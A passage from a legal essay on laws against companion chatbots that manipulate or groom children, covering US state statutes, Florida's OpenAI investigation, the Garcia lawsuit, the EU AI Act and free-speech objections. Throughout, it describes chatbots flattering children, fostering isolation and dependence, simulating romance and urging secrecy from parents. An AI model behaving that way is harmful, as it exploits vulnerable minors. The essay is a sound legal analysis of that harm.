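| Recklessness (GUARD Act) | The company offered the chatbot despite being aware of a serious risk that it was doing what the bill forbids | Test results; complaints that reached the people in charge; minutes of a decision to keep a feature |
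| "Ought to know" | A reasonable person with the company's information would have realised | The same results and complaints, even if nobody drew the right conclusion |
| Failure to prevent | The chatbot did what the law forbids; the company must then prove that its precautions were reasonable | Records of tests before release, persona reviews and repairs, or the lack of them |

In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for some of this material. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the subpoena sought documents on user engagement and retention, minors, company policies and "model sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (ABC News, 2026) describes the investigation as concerning users'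 safety. Such documents could show whether anyone pursued longer use despite a known danger to children.

### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of a shooting at Florida State University the year before. The case does not concern grooming, but Uthmeier also blamed ChatGPT for self-harm and suicides among children, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

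Uthmeier said that a person who had written ChatGPT's messages would face a murder charge. He accepted that ChatGPT "is not a person", according to Newsday, but thought his office still had a duty to look for criminal responsibility. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied any responsibility for the shooting and said it had shared information with the police on its own initiative.

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, relies on the state's accomplice law, under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. This theory at least has a human offender, but an accomplice ordinarily has to intend to help, so prosecutors would again need someone at the company with the right state of mind. Their subpoena asked for policies and training materials on threats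 of harm, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and charts of the company's executives and senior managers on three dates. The charts would help them work out whose knowledge might count as OpenAI's.

The accomplice theory could apply to grooming only if a chatbot had helped a human abuser, because a chatbot that isolates a child on its own has no one to be an accomplice to.

The investigation had not led to a reported charge by late September 2026. Uthmeier filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June, but on 29 September Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the criminal investigation as an inquiry into "possible" charges. Three weeks earlier, Uthmeier had proposed a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot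 crimes*). He may have had political reasons, but a prosecutor confident of convicting OpenAI under existing law would have had less need for a new one.

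## Rules that ban listed conduct without asking about intention

Listed-conduct rules name what a companion chatbot must not do to a child and make the operator responsible for preventing it, without requiring proof that anyone intended abuse. Washington and Connecticut both enacted such rules in 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and treat a breach as an unfair trade practice, which does not carry a prison sentence.

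### Washington's eight techniques

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) imposes some duties towards every user, such as a notice that the chatbot is not human. Its rules for minors apply if the operator knows that the user is under 18, or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then repeat the notice every hour and take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue. It must also take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The act gives eight examples:

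- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave
- output designed to promote isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
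- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship going

If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old girl to keep their talks secret from her mother, the state does not have to show why, only that the operator knew her age (or aimed the product at children) and did not take reasonable measures to prevent such messages. The product manager who read that his chatbot advised secrecy in 12% of test conversations, and kept the training that caused this, was safe under luring law because he only wanted longer sessions. Under these rules, he would have great difficulty arguing that he took reasonable measures.

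One bad message does not automatically break the law. An operator that tests its chatbot and fixes the problems it finds may have done everything reasonable, even if it still misses an occasional bad reply. The standard is therefore close to negligence.

Intention can still matter, because praise, isolation and discouraging breaks count only if the output is "designed" to have the effect described. A court might read that word as referring to how the output works or to what somebody at the company intended. On the second reading, an operator could argue that nobody designed the isolation and that the model learned it from romance fiction. The examples about secrets and guilt do not include the word "designed".

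The bigger weakness is the requirement that the operator know the user's age. A 13-year-old who gives a false date of birth to an app for adults gets none of these protections until the company learns their real age, which gives the company a reason not to check.

Enforcement is also weaker than it first appears. Breaking the new law counts as breaking Washington's Consumer Protection Act, under which the attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation and injured people can sue. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* and other summaries describe this as a private right of action, but summaries disagree about whether plaintiffs can claim statutory damages, a fixed sum that requires no proof of loss. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) lists them, while LexBlog reports that there are none. The text of the new law sets no amount, so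 LexBlog seems to be right. The Consumer Protection Act also compensates only injury to "business or property", which the state's Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) does not include personal injury. A family could probably recover the subscription fee, but not damages for harm to their daughter.

### Connecticut and the aim of longer use

Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The law copies Washington's eight techniques almost item by item but sets a stricter age standard. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the duties begin when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. If a girl mentions her seventh-grade homework, the operator has reason to believe she is a minor, whatever date of birth she entered.

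The operator may not offer her the chatbot unless it has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards". This test is only as demanding as those standards. If most companion apps do little to stop their characters asking for secrets, an operator could argue that doing little is enough.

Connecticut's law also kept more language about purpose. It covers a manipulative technique only if the technique is "intended to extend interaction" between the child and the chatbot. This differs greatly from the purpose in a grooming offence, because an operator's ordinary commercial aim satisfies it. But an attorney general would still have to prove that aim. Secrecy advice might fall outside the list if it appeared only because the chatbot was imitating a forbidden romance and had no connection with keeping anyone online.

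Other parts of the same section fill some of that gap. They forbid interacting romantically with a minor or discouraging one from seeking help from an "appropriate adult", whatever the aim. They would therefore cover a message telling a girl not to ask her mother for help, even if the message did nothing to prolong the conversation, but they might not cover one telling her not to mention the chatbot to her mother.

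Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions. The act sets no penalty of its own, but Connecticut's general law on unfair trade practices allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that terms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence" are not fully defined, and it is hard to say how much dependence on a chatbot would be appropriate.

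### How the lists compare with grooming

The table compares the listed techniques with the stages of grooming that Winters and colleagues described. It also covers two other state laws, Georgia's and New York's.

| Conduct | Nearest stage of grooming | Washington | Connecticut | Georgia | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from family or friends | Gaining access and isolating | If "designed" to promote it | If meant to extend use | Banned | Banned |
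| Secrets from parents | Keeping control | Banned | If meant to extend use | Banned | Only secrets about the chatbot |
| Simulated romance | Building trust | Banned | Banned | Banned | Covered by a ban on claiming a personal relationship |
| Praise | Building trust | If excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use | If excessive and meant to extend use | If excessive and designed to deepen attachment or prolong use | Any flattery |
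| Guilt at leaving | Keeping control, loosely | Banned | If meant to extend use | Banned | Covered by a ban on "emotional appeals" |

("Banned" here means that the operator has a duty to prevent the conduct, usually by reasonable measures.)

The lists of banned conduct match grooming fairly well on isolation, secrecy and trust, but legislators seem to have been thinking just as much about addictive products. The ban on asking for purchases, for example, has no counterpart in grooming, where the adult usually gives the presents. The lists also don't try to reproduce the order of the stages of grooming, which is sensible because a chatbot may ask for secrecy before anything else has happened.

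A list can also miss things. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus told Washington legislators that the most powerful technique these chatbots use, referring to themselves in the first person, was not on the list, and it still isn't.

### Georgia and California

Georgia's governor signed SB 540 in May 2026 (Georgia Senate Press Office, 2026), though the industry group CCIA (2026) had asked him to veto it. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

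The list in the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) resembles Washington's, but most of it applies when the operator either knew or "reasonably should have known" that the user was a minor. Its rule on secrets is also simpler. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a minor to keep secrets from a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted adult, and the rule doesn't mention design, attachment or longer use.

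Georgia's definition of a companion chatbot is narrower, however, covering only systems that retain information about the user, sustain a dialogue about personal matters *and* ask unprompted questions about emotions. The law might therefore not apply at all to a chatbot that flirts and remembers what the user tells it, but asks about feelings only after the user mentions them.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, for up to $10,000 per knowing violation, plus compensation. Each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected. If a company knowingly let its chatbot ask 1,000 children for secrets over 30 days, it could owe up to 1,000 × 30 × $10,000, or $300 million, before compensation.

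California began with a much milder law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the child every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against some sexual content. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that the law lacks the stronger bans on manipulative techniques. But an injured person in California can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, unlike families in Georgia or Connecticut.

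In September 2026 California added a second law. Developers must now work out what dangers their chatbots pose to children, explain what they have done to remove them, and let an outside auditor check. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Audits could make up for a weakness of any list of banned conduct, because an auditor can look for harmful patterns that no legislator thought of.

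### New York's broader ban

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S 9051 on 28 October 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features". They include encouraging self-isolation, sexually explicit content and secrecy about the chatbot, as well as expressing personal opinions, claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, and using personal information that the user supplied more than twelve hours earlier.

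Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures, but New York bans them outright from providing these features to minors. The law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, including a general assistant that helps with homework, but exempts customer service and some other uses.

An operator may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to check the user's age and the user is not a "covered minor," meaning someone the operator actually knows is under 18. That definition resembles Washington's standard, but because checking is also required, an operator that provides the features without checking anyone's age breaks the law even if all its users are adults. The operator cannot just accept a user's word that he is an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either does not use government identification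 or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

The Business Council opposed an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, calling its definitions overbroad and warning that it would cut minors off from useful educational and research tools. The legislature narrowed the bill in some ways. As introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have banned a chatbot from calling itself "I" and let injured people sue. The final version does neither, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

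The ban on flattery, by contrast, became broader. The January bill covered only output that put flattery ahead of the user's safety, while the signed law covers any output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". This is the least qualified of New York's bans, yet compliments are one of the weakest signs of grooming, because harmless adults give them so often.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media nevertheless called the New York law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). He may be right even if, as Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy, the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

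| Law | What the operator must know about age | Who can sue | Maximum civil sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | That the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | Attorney general; people who lost money or property | $7,500 per violation (penalty) |
| Connecticut SB 5 | That the user is a minor, or facts giving reason to believe it | Attorney general | $5,000 per wilful violation (penalty) |
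| Georgia SB 540 | What it reasonably should have known, in most cases | Attorney general | $10,000 per knowing violation, per user, per day (penalty) |
| New York S 9051 | It must check before offering listed features | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation (penalty) |
| California SB 243 | That the user is a minor | Injured people | The greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation |

### Pennsylvania's two bills

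Pennsylvania, whose corruption-of-minors statute is broad, has considered much more specific rules for chatbots. The state Senate passed SB 1090 almost unanimously in March 2026 (Karbal, 2026, *Pa. Senate passes bill regulating AI chatbots used by children and teens*). The bill's modest safeguards include a reminder every three hours, to users the operator knows are children, that the companion is not human (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *Pa. Senate AI chatbot safety bill passes*).

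The House preferred its own bill, HB 2006, sponsored by Representative Melissa Shusterman. Pennsylvania House Democrats say it would require age checks, parental consent and protocols for suicidal or violent users. The House passed it 133 to 70 on 28 September and sent it to the Senate, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). Fines could reach $100,000 per day for each violation. Jason Ortitay, the leading Republican on the committee, objected that companies would have to collect more information about everyone and would end up with records of which users were children. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, made a similar objection and called the bill's mandates vague.

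Neither bill appears to have become law. Unpassed bills lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends, which it did on 30 November, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in 2027.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a broader ban that does not list messages. Article 5(1)(b) of its AI Act prohibits selling or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the "objective, or the effect," of materially distorting the person's behaviour, and the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

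The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered systems that exploited a vulnerability "in order to" distort behaviour, which is a purpose test. The final act covers systems that have this "effect" even if nobody sought it, and under its preamble the company need not have intended significant harm. The operator of a chatbot that isolates lonely children could not defend itself by proving that the chatbot picked up the habit by imitating fiction.

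However, the threshold of significant harm excludes many cases. Suppose a chatbot persuades a 13-year-old to hide their conversations from her mother, and she does so for a month, then grows bored and deletes the app. Her behaviour changed, but it would be hard to show that significant harm occurred or was likely. Washington's law could cover the same message without evidence of any harm. If the girl stopped eating or gave up all her friends, the case under the European law would be much stronger. That law's preamble allows for harms that accumulate over time, as they might in a relationship of hundreds of small messages.

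The Commission's February 2025 guidelines recognise that human-like AI can exploit children by fostering unhealthy emotional attachment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle what the article means. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so regulators have reason to reserve the ban for serious cases.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

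Before any of these lists existed, Megan Garcia tried to hold a chatbot company to the standards of child-solicitation law. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who lived in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI characters. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court. She alleged that the product was dangerously designed, that the company had failed to warn families, and that chatbots had engaged her son in sexual role-play and encouraged his dependence on them.

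Most of Garcia's claims came from ordinary product liability, negligence and consumer law, but she also made a more unusual claim of negligence per se. Under this doctrine, someone who breaks a law meant to protect a particular group can be liable in a civil case to a member of that group who suffers the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness separately. Garcia relied on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors, including Florida's statute on using a computer to solicit a child. She argued that the company had violated them by knowingly designing a sexualised product that would deceive children.

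This approach requires neither a prosecutor nor proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it still requires the elements of the borrowed offence. Florida's computer-solicitation offence requires that a person knowingly use an online service to seduce, solicit, lure or entice a child into unlawful sexual conduct. Somebody would eventually have had to explain how a company does this through messages that no employee wrote.

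On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the other claims go ahead, including the one based on the solicitation laws. She was ruling on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, a stage at which a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The ruling therefore did not find that Character.AI had solicited anyone, and it does not bind other courts.

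Conway also held that Character.AI was a product for liability purposes where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. She accepted that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She found that the defendants had compared chatbots to films and video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model should be treated the same way.

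The judge left open whether chatbot output is speech, although some people took her decision as a ruling that it is not. The question was still unresolved when the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, along with settlements of similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. A trial might have shown whether solicitation law can apply to a chatbot company.

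### The free-speech objection

Opponents of listed-conduct rules in the United States can argue as follows:

1. A chatbot's replies are speech, or children at least have a right to read them.
2. A ban on flattery, or on encouraging secrets, restricts replies because of their content.
3. Flattery and advice to keep a secret do not belong to the narrow categories of speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, such as threats, fraud and incitement.
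4. The state must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny, by proving that the ban serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.
5. The lists restrict more than necessary.

If every step is right, the parts of these laws that concern words are unconstitutional.

The opening step may hold despite *Garcia*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' rights and did not need to give foreign governments any. Similarly, a girl may have a right to read a chatbot's story about dragons even if the software has no speech rights. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the propaganda. Still, a state ban on chatbots discussing evolution would surely raise a First Amendment problem, and it would be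 strange if the answer depended on whether the software had something to express.

A better reply to the claim about content is that states are regulating the design of a product. This argument works well for reminders to return, hourly notices and New York's twelve-hour limit on memory, because a regulator can check those features without judging anyone's opinions. It works less well for rules about secrets and praise, because an operator can comply only by changing what the chatbot tells children, and a regulator has to read the chatbot's replies to check compliance. In *Garcia*, Conway drew a similar distinction between defects in the app and the ideas expressed in it, and "don't tell your mother" seems to be an expressed idea, which weakens the state's argument.

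### Speech integral to crime

Grooming laws can rely on the First Amendment exception for speech integral to a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), union members picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars, a refusal that would have broken Missouri's competition law. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect picketing that was an essential part of that violation. A man's compliments to a child can lose their protection in the same way if they are part of a plan to abuse her.

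If a chatbot has no such plan, its compliments are not part of any crime. The state cannot solve this by outlawing the compliments themselves, because by that reasoning any banned speech would be integral to the crime of saying it. The exception for speech integral to a crime therefore depends on the speaker's purpose, which listed-conduct rules were written to leave out.

Some items on the lists don't need this exception. States may prohibit misleading commercial speech, which seems to cover a chatbot that claims to be human while its operator charges for the relationship. The First Amendment also doesn't protect providing minors with sexual material that is obscene for them. Neither rule supports the ban on encouraging secrets unless the secret is part of some deception or sexual content.

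### Counterman and civil penalties

Opponents can also cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that a state must also prove the speaker was at least reckless about how others would take the words, even though the First Amendment does not protect true threats.

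None of the laws in the table above requires recklessness for every violation. Opponents can ask why a state should have to prove less to punish a compliment than to punish a threat.

Although Counterman faced prison and these companies face civil penalties, civil penalties can also suppress speech. The rule in *Counterman* grew out of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a civil case in which an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 for libel. The Court required more proof of fault in such cases because ruinous damages can silence a newspaper as effectively as prosecution. A fine of $25,000 per violation could persuade a company to make its chatbot avoid whole subjects with teenagers.

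Civil law sometimes allows a lower standard. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person can recover for actual harm from a false statement by proving negligence. Washington and Georgia could compare their duty to take reasonable measures to the negligence standard. New York would find the comparison harder, because its ban has no reasonable-measures defence.

Under free speech law, a company's state of mind matters only if the state may punish that kind of speech at all. A state could not fine a newspaper for a favourable review even if it proved recklessness, and the same proof would not make a ban on harmless praise from a chatbot lawful.

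### Whether the lists go too far

The level of scrutiny a court applies to these laws may decide whether they survive. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, to a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check visitors' ages. Its reasoning depended on minors having no right to see such material. That reasoning helps a state that wants age checks before sexual role-play, but it does not obviously extend to rules about praise or secrets.

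Some courts may extend it anyway. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio in a case about a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, accuse the court of relying on one-sided horror stories and warn that age-check laws are spreading beyond pornography. Supporters of the chatbot laws can reasonably be encouraged by the decision.

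If strict scrutiny does apply, states will struggle to supply the evidence. When the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on violent video games in 2011, it required proof of a direct causal link to harm and dismissed studies that showed only a correlation. For companion chatbots, the best experiment on manipulative goodbyes measured how many seconds adults stayed in a conversation, rather than harm to children. States have much stronger grounds for banning encouragement of self-harm than for banning compliments, and New York's unqualified ban on flattery is probably the most likely of these rules to fail. A narrower ban on encouraging a child to hide the chatbot from every adult would be easier to defend, because it leaves almost everything else open for discussion. Lists also give operators more warning than the phrase "corrupts the morals", which Pennsylvania's courts accepted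 in *Randall*, though "inappropriate emotional dependence" is not much clearer.

No reported suit had challenged the Washington, Connecticut, Georgia or New York chatbot laws by early December 2026. On 13 November, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a closely related suit against a different New York law, which will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. NetChoice, a trade group, argues that the state cannot make companies deliver its preferred message, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

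A win for NetChoice would not necessarily endanger the chatbot notices. "This is not a human" is a plain fact about the product, and courts have long let states require factual disclosures more readily than contested health warnings. The bans on particular replies raise a different question because they restrict speech instead of compelling it.

### Children who are unsafe at home

"Don't tell your parents" is good advice for some children, though most people hear it as a warning sign. A girl whose stepfather is abusing her may need to call a helpline without his knowledge. A gay teenager may have good reason to think his parents will throw him out if they learn he is gay. A chatbot that answered "you should tell your parents" could put either of them in danger, and an operator worried about penalties might well train it to give that answer every time.

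The wording of the laws makes a large difference. Suppose the girl asks a chatbot whether to tell her stepfather that she plans to speak to her school counsellor, and the chatbot advises her not to tell him.

- In Washington, the operator could argue that this was not a technique for prolonging an emotional relationship, and that "parents or other trusted adults" refers to parents she can trust.
- In Connecticut, the advice was not intended to extend her use of the chatbot, so it should be lawful. The purpose wording that weakens the ban elsewhere protects her here.
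- In Georgia, the advice encourages her to keep a secret from a parent or guardian, if the stepfather counts as one. The operator's best argument would be that he is not a "trusted adult", but the law names parents and guardians without clearly requiring that the child can trust them.
- In New York, the ban covers secrecy about the chatbot itself, so the advice about the counsellor would be lawful. Advice to delete the conversation before he sees it might not be.

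Under New York's rules, if she mentions the abuse on Monday and comes back on Thursday, the chatbot cannot use what she told it, because more than twelve hours have passed. It also cannot ask an unprompted question about her emotions that goes beyond a direct response to what she wrote. These rules would stop the chatbot from exploiting her loneliness, but they might also stop it from checking whether she is all right.

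Supporters of the bans can reply that a companion chatbot is a poor confidant because it is not a person, and that children in danger need an adult who can act. That is true, and it suggests a better rule. A good school counsellor would not tell the girl to inform her stepfather, nor would she promise to keep the abuse secret. She would involve someone able to protect her. A law could let a chatbot advise a child not to tell a particular adult if it believes that doing so would be dangerous, provided that it directs her to another adult or a helpline and does not ask her to hide the chatbot from everyone.

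Such an exception might not need new legislation. Georgia's attorney general can issue guidance on what counts as reasonable measures, and New York's can make rules to carry out the law, though neither can rewrite a ban. In Washington, the question of whether to allow an exception would probably first come up when an operator had to explain why its chatbot had told a frightened child to keep quiet.

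## Whether the corruption-of-minors test carries over to chatbots

Pennsylvania's courts have defended the words "any act" in the corruption-of-minors statute on the ground that nobody could list every way to corrupt a child. New York's legislators named twelve unsafe chatbot features, and software that composes its own replies may well produce a thirteenth. This is the main attraction of using the older statute as a model. The argument for doing so goes like this:

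1. The law may punish conduct that tends to harm a minor, even if nothing about it is sexually explicit.
2. The tendency lies in the conduct and its effect on the child, so nobody has to prove a sexual purpose.
3. Companion chatbots flatter children, isolate them and ask them to keep secrets, which is conduct of this kind.
4. A rule that binds people should not stop applying because a machine did the same thing.
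5. The operator should therefore answer for what its chatbot does.

### Who holds the equal-treatment premise

The attorneys general of 44 states and territories have argued that conduct that would be unlawful or even criminal for humans is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They wrote this in a letter to Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies and other AI companies on 25 August 2025, after internal documents revealed that Meta approved of AI assistants flirting and role-playing romance with children as young as eight. They added that the assistants' conduct "appears to be prohibited by our respective criminal laws".

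The attorneys general did not name any of those laws or explain who would be guilty of breaking them. Their closing warning addressed only companies that "knowingly harm kids". Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, went further in a press release quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, accusing technology companies of "recklessly" putting children in harm's way. CHILD USA, a child protection group, quotes the sentence about machines without the words "or even criminal" and treats the letter as a warning about consumer law, a weaker claim than the attorneys general made and a much easier one to defend.

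Other supporters also focus mainly on civil liability. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a provider should be liable for its chatbot's advice whenever a human who gave the same advice would be. He thinks a chatbot can't be responsible itself because it is not a person. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) treats AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so a company that replaces its human writers with software would still be liable for inaccuracies.

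### Morals and welfare

The best-supported part of the argument is the claim that the law may punish conduct that is not explicit. Gregory Person argued that his messages were not obscene, but he failed because obscenity is not an element of the offence. Luring laws can also cover a friendly message.

But the argument is about harm, while Pennsylvania's statute protects morals. If a chatbot teaches a 13-year-old to lie to her mother, the statute fits reasonably well, because the trial judge in *Slocum* treated lies and deceit as evidence of corrupted morals. It fits less well if the chatbot convinces her that her friends despise her and she stops seeing them, because this isolates her without making her dishonest. Yet the isolation may do her more damage than the lying. When the Washington State Legislature explained why minors needed protection from companion chatbots, it mentioned emotional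 dependency, sexual material and the reinforcement of harmful thoughts, which mostly concern welfare rather than morals.

The Pennsylvania offence of endangering the welfare of children, which Judge Donohue contrasted with corruption, fits this concern better. It applies only to a parent, guardian or other person supervising the child's welfare. In *Pennsylvania v. Cardwell* (1986), the Pennsylvania Superior Court held that a failure to act can be enough. That holding could help prosecutors pursue a company that ignores a known danger, but they would first have to show that the company was supervising the child's welfare. Few parents who let a child download an app think they have given its maker that responsibility.

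### Age and the mental element

The corruption statute applies to "whoever, being of the age of 18 years and upwards", and the Pennsylvania General Assembly defines "whoever" to include any person, which in law can include a company. The legislature cannot have meant to count a company's age from its founding, because the statute would then cover Google, founded in 1998, but not OpenAI, founded in 2015. A court would more sensibly look at the age of the manager whose conduct it was attributing to the company, so the age limit would exclude the chatbot but not its operator. A legislature could also easily leave the limit out of a new law.

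The mental element is harder to adapt, as the Superior Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. DeWalt* (2000) illustrates. Wanda DeWalt was on her back porch with two other adults, doing a sort of striptease, while three boys aged 11 to 13 watched from a neighbouring roof. When she pulled down her jeans, her underwear came down too. A jury convicted her of indecent exposure and corruption of minors, but the court reversed both convictions. Judge Todd wrote that corruption requires "knowing, intentional acts", and that the evidence suggested DeWalt had not meant to remove her underwear.

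DeWalt deliberately pulled down her jeans, and a second garment came down with them. If she did not intend that, then a company that deliberately releases a chatbot does not intend a request for secrecy that nobody there wrote or expected. DeWalt's defence would have been much weaker if she had known that the two garments always came down together. The product manager who read the tester's report and kept the training is closer to that situation.

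Judge Tamilia added in a concurring opinion that the charge should fail if adolescents inadvertently see a performance meant for willing adults. The operator of an adults-only app might make a similar argument. Replika, for example, told 404 Media that it had designed its product exclusively for users 18 and over. But a company that knows children give false birth dates can hardly call their presence inadvertent.

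The Pennsylvania statute's strictness about age would also help prosecutors. A court presumes that the accused knew the minor's age unless there is proof to the contrary, and a mistake about the age of a child under 16 is no defence. An operator therefore could not avoid liability by pointing to the false date of birth that a 13-year-old had entered. The statute would protect that child better than Washington's chatbot law, which depends on what the operator knows unless the product is directed to minors.

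### Conduct made only of words

Testers have recorded companion chatbots encouraging secrets and turning children against their friends, so the factual premise is largely true. A chatbot's tendencies are also easier to measure than a man's, because a tester can repeat roughly the same friendship 1,000 times and count the chatbot's requests for secrecy, whereas nobody can rerun Samuel Slocum's friendship with his young neighbour. But neither that count nor any test in which adults or software play the child can measure what those requests do to a child's character.

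The main Pennsylvania cases also involved more than messages. Slocum and Person were each guilty of a second offence that depended on where the child physically was. Person was guilty of interference with custody, and Stabile held that even a 22-minute trip could be enough for that offence. Slocum was guilty of concealing the boy, and Judge Donohue of the Pennsylvania Superior Court would not have upheld his corruption conviction without that second offence.

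A chatbot cannot take a child anywhere, so a case against its operator would resemble *Cerco*, which concerned Facebook messages and is the weakest of these precedents.

### What equal treatment would require

A rule about conduct that would be criminal "if done by humans" does not specify which human to compare with the chatbot. In Canada, a man who asks a 13-year-old girl to keep their talks secret commits luring if he is preparing to abuse her, but not if he is only lonely. A chatbot that makes the same request without any sexual purpose resembles the lonely man, so equal treatment would mean acquitting it too.

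MacCarthy accepts that human defences come with the principle, writing that a chatbot would have a free speech defence if a human speaker would. It is hard to see why the absence of a criminal purpose should not be a defence too. Ayres and Balkin, who want the law to judge AI systems by objective standards, could reply that software does not need the protection that a purpose requirement gives to people. They may be right, but that is an argument for treating machines more strictly than people.

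The tendency test avoids some of this difficulty because a human can be guilty of corrupting a minor without any sexual purpose. But he must still act deliberately, and probably recklessly. Under equal treatment, those requirements still apply when the messages come from software.

The premise works much better in civil law, where liability often does not depend on purpose. According to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, a Munich court has ruled, subject to appeal, that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries. A defamatory summary does the same harm to the person it defames whether or not Google meant any.

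Even in civil law, the premise does not determine how much fault the law should require. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their AI agents cause, or liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. AOC Safe Environment's *Could Artificial Intelligence Be Liable For Grooming Children?* compares an AI company to a negligent parent, the maker of a defective product and an employer. These comparisons lead to different rules, because a parent might escape liability by taking reasonable care, while an employer who took reasonable care can still be liable for an employee's wrongdoing.

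Copying a rule written for humans also does not always produce a useful one. Martone (2025), in *AI is Sexually Harassing Our Kids. Here’s How Legislators Can Stop It*, proposes letting users and parents sue chatbot developers under rules modelled on sexual harassment law, which would cover conduct such as repeated explicit messages and unsolicited explicit images. Those rules would help many children, but they would not cover a chatbot that relied on compliments and secrets.

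### Breach of trust and product defects

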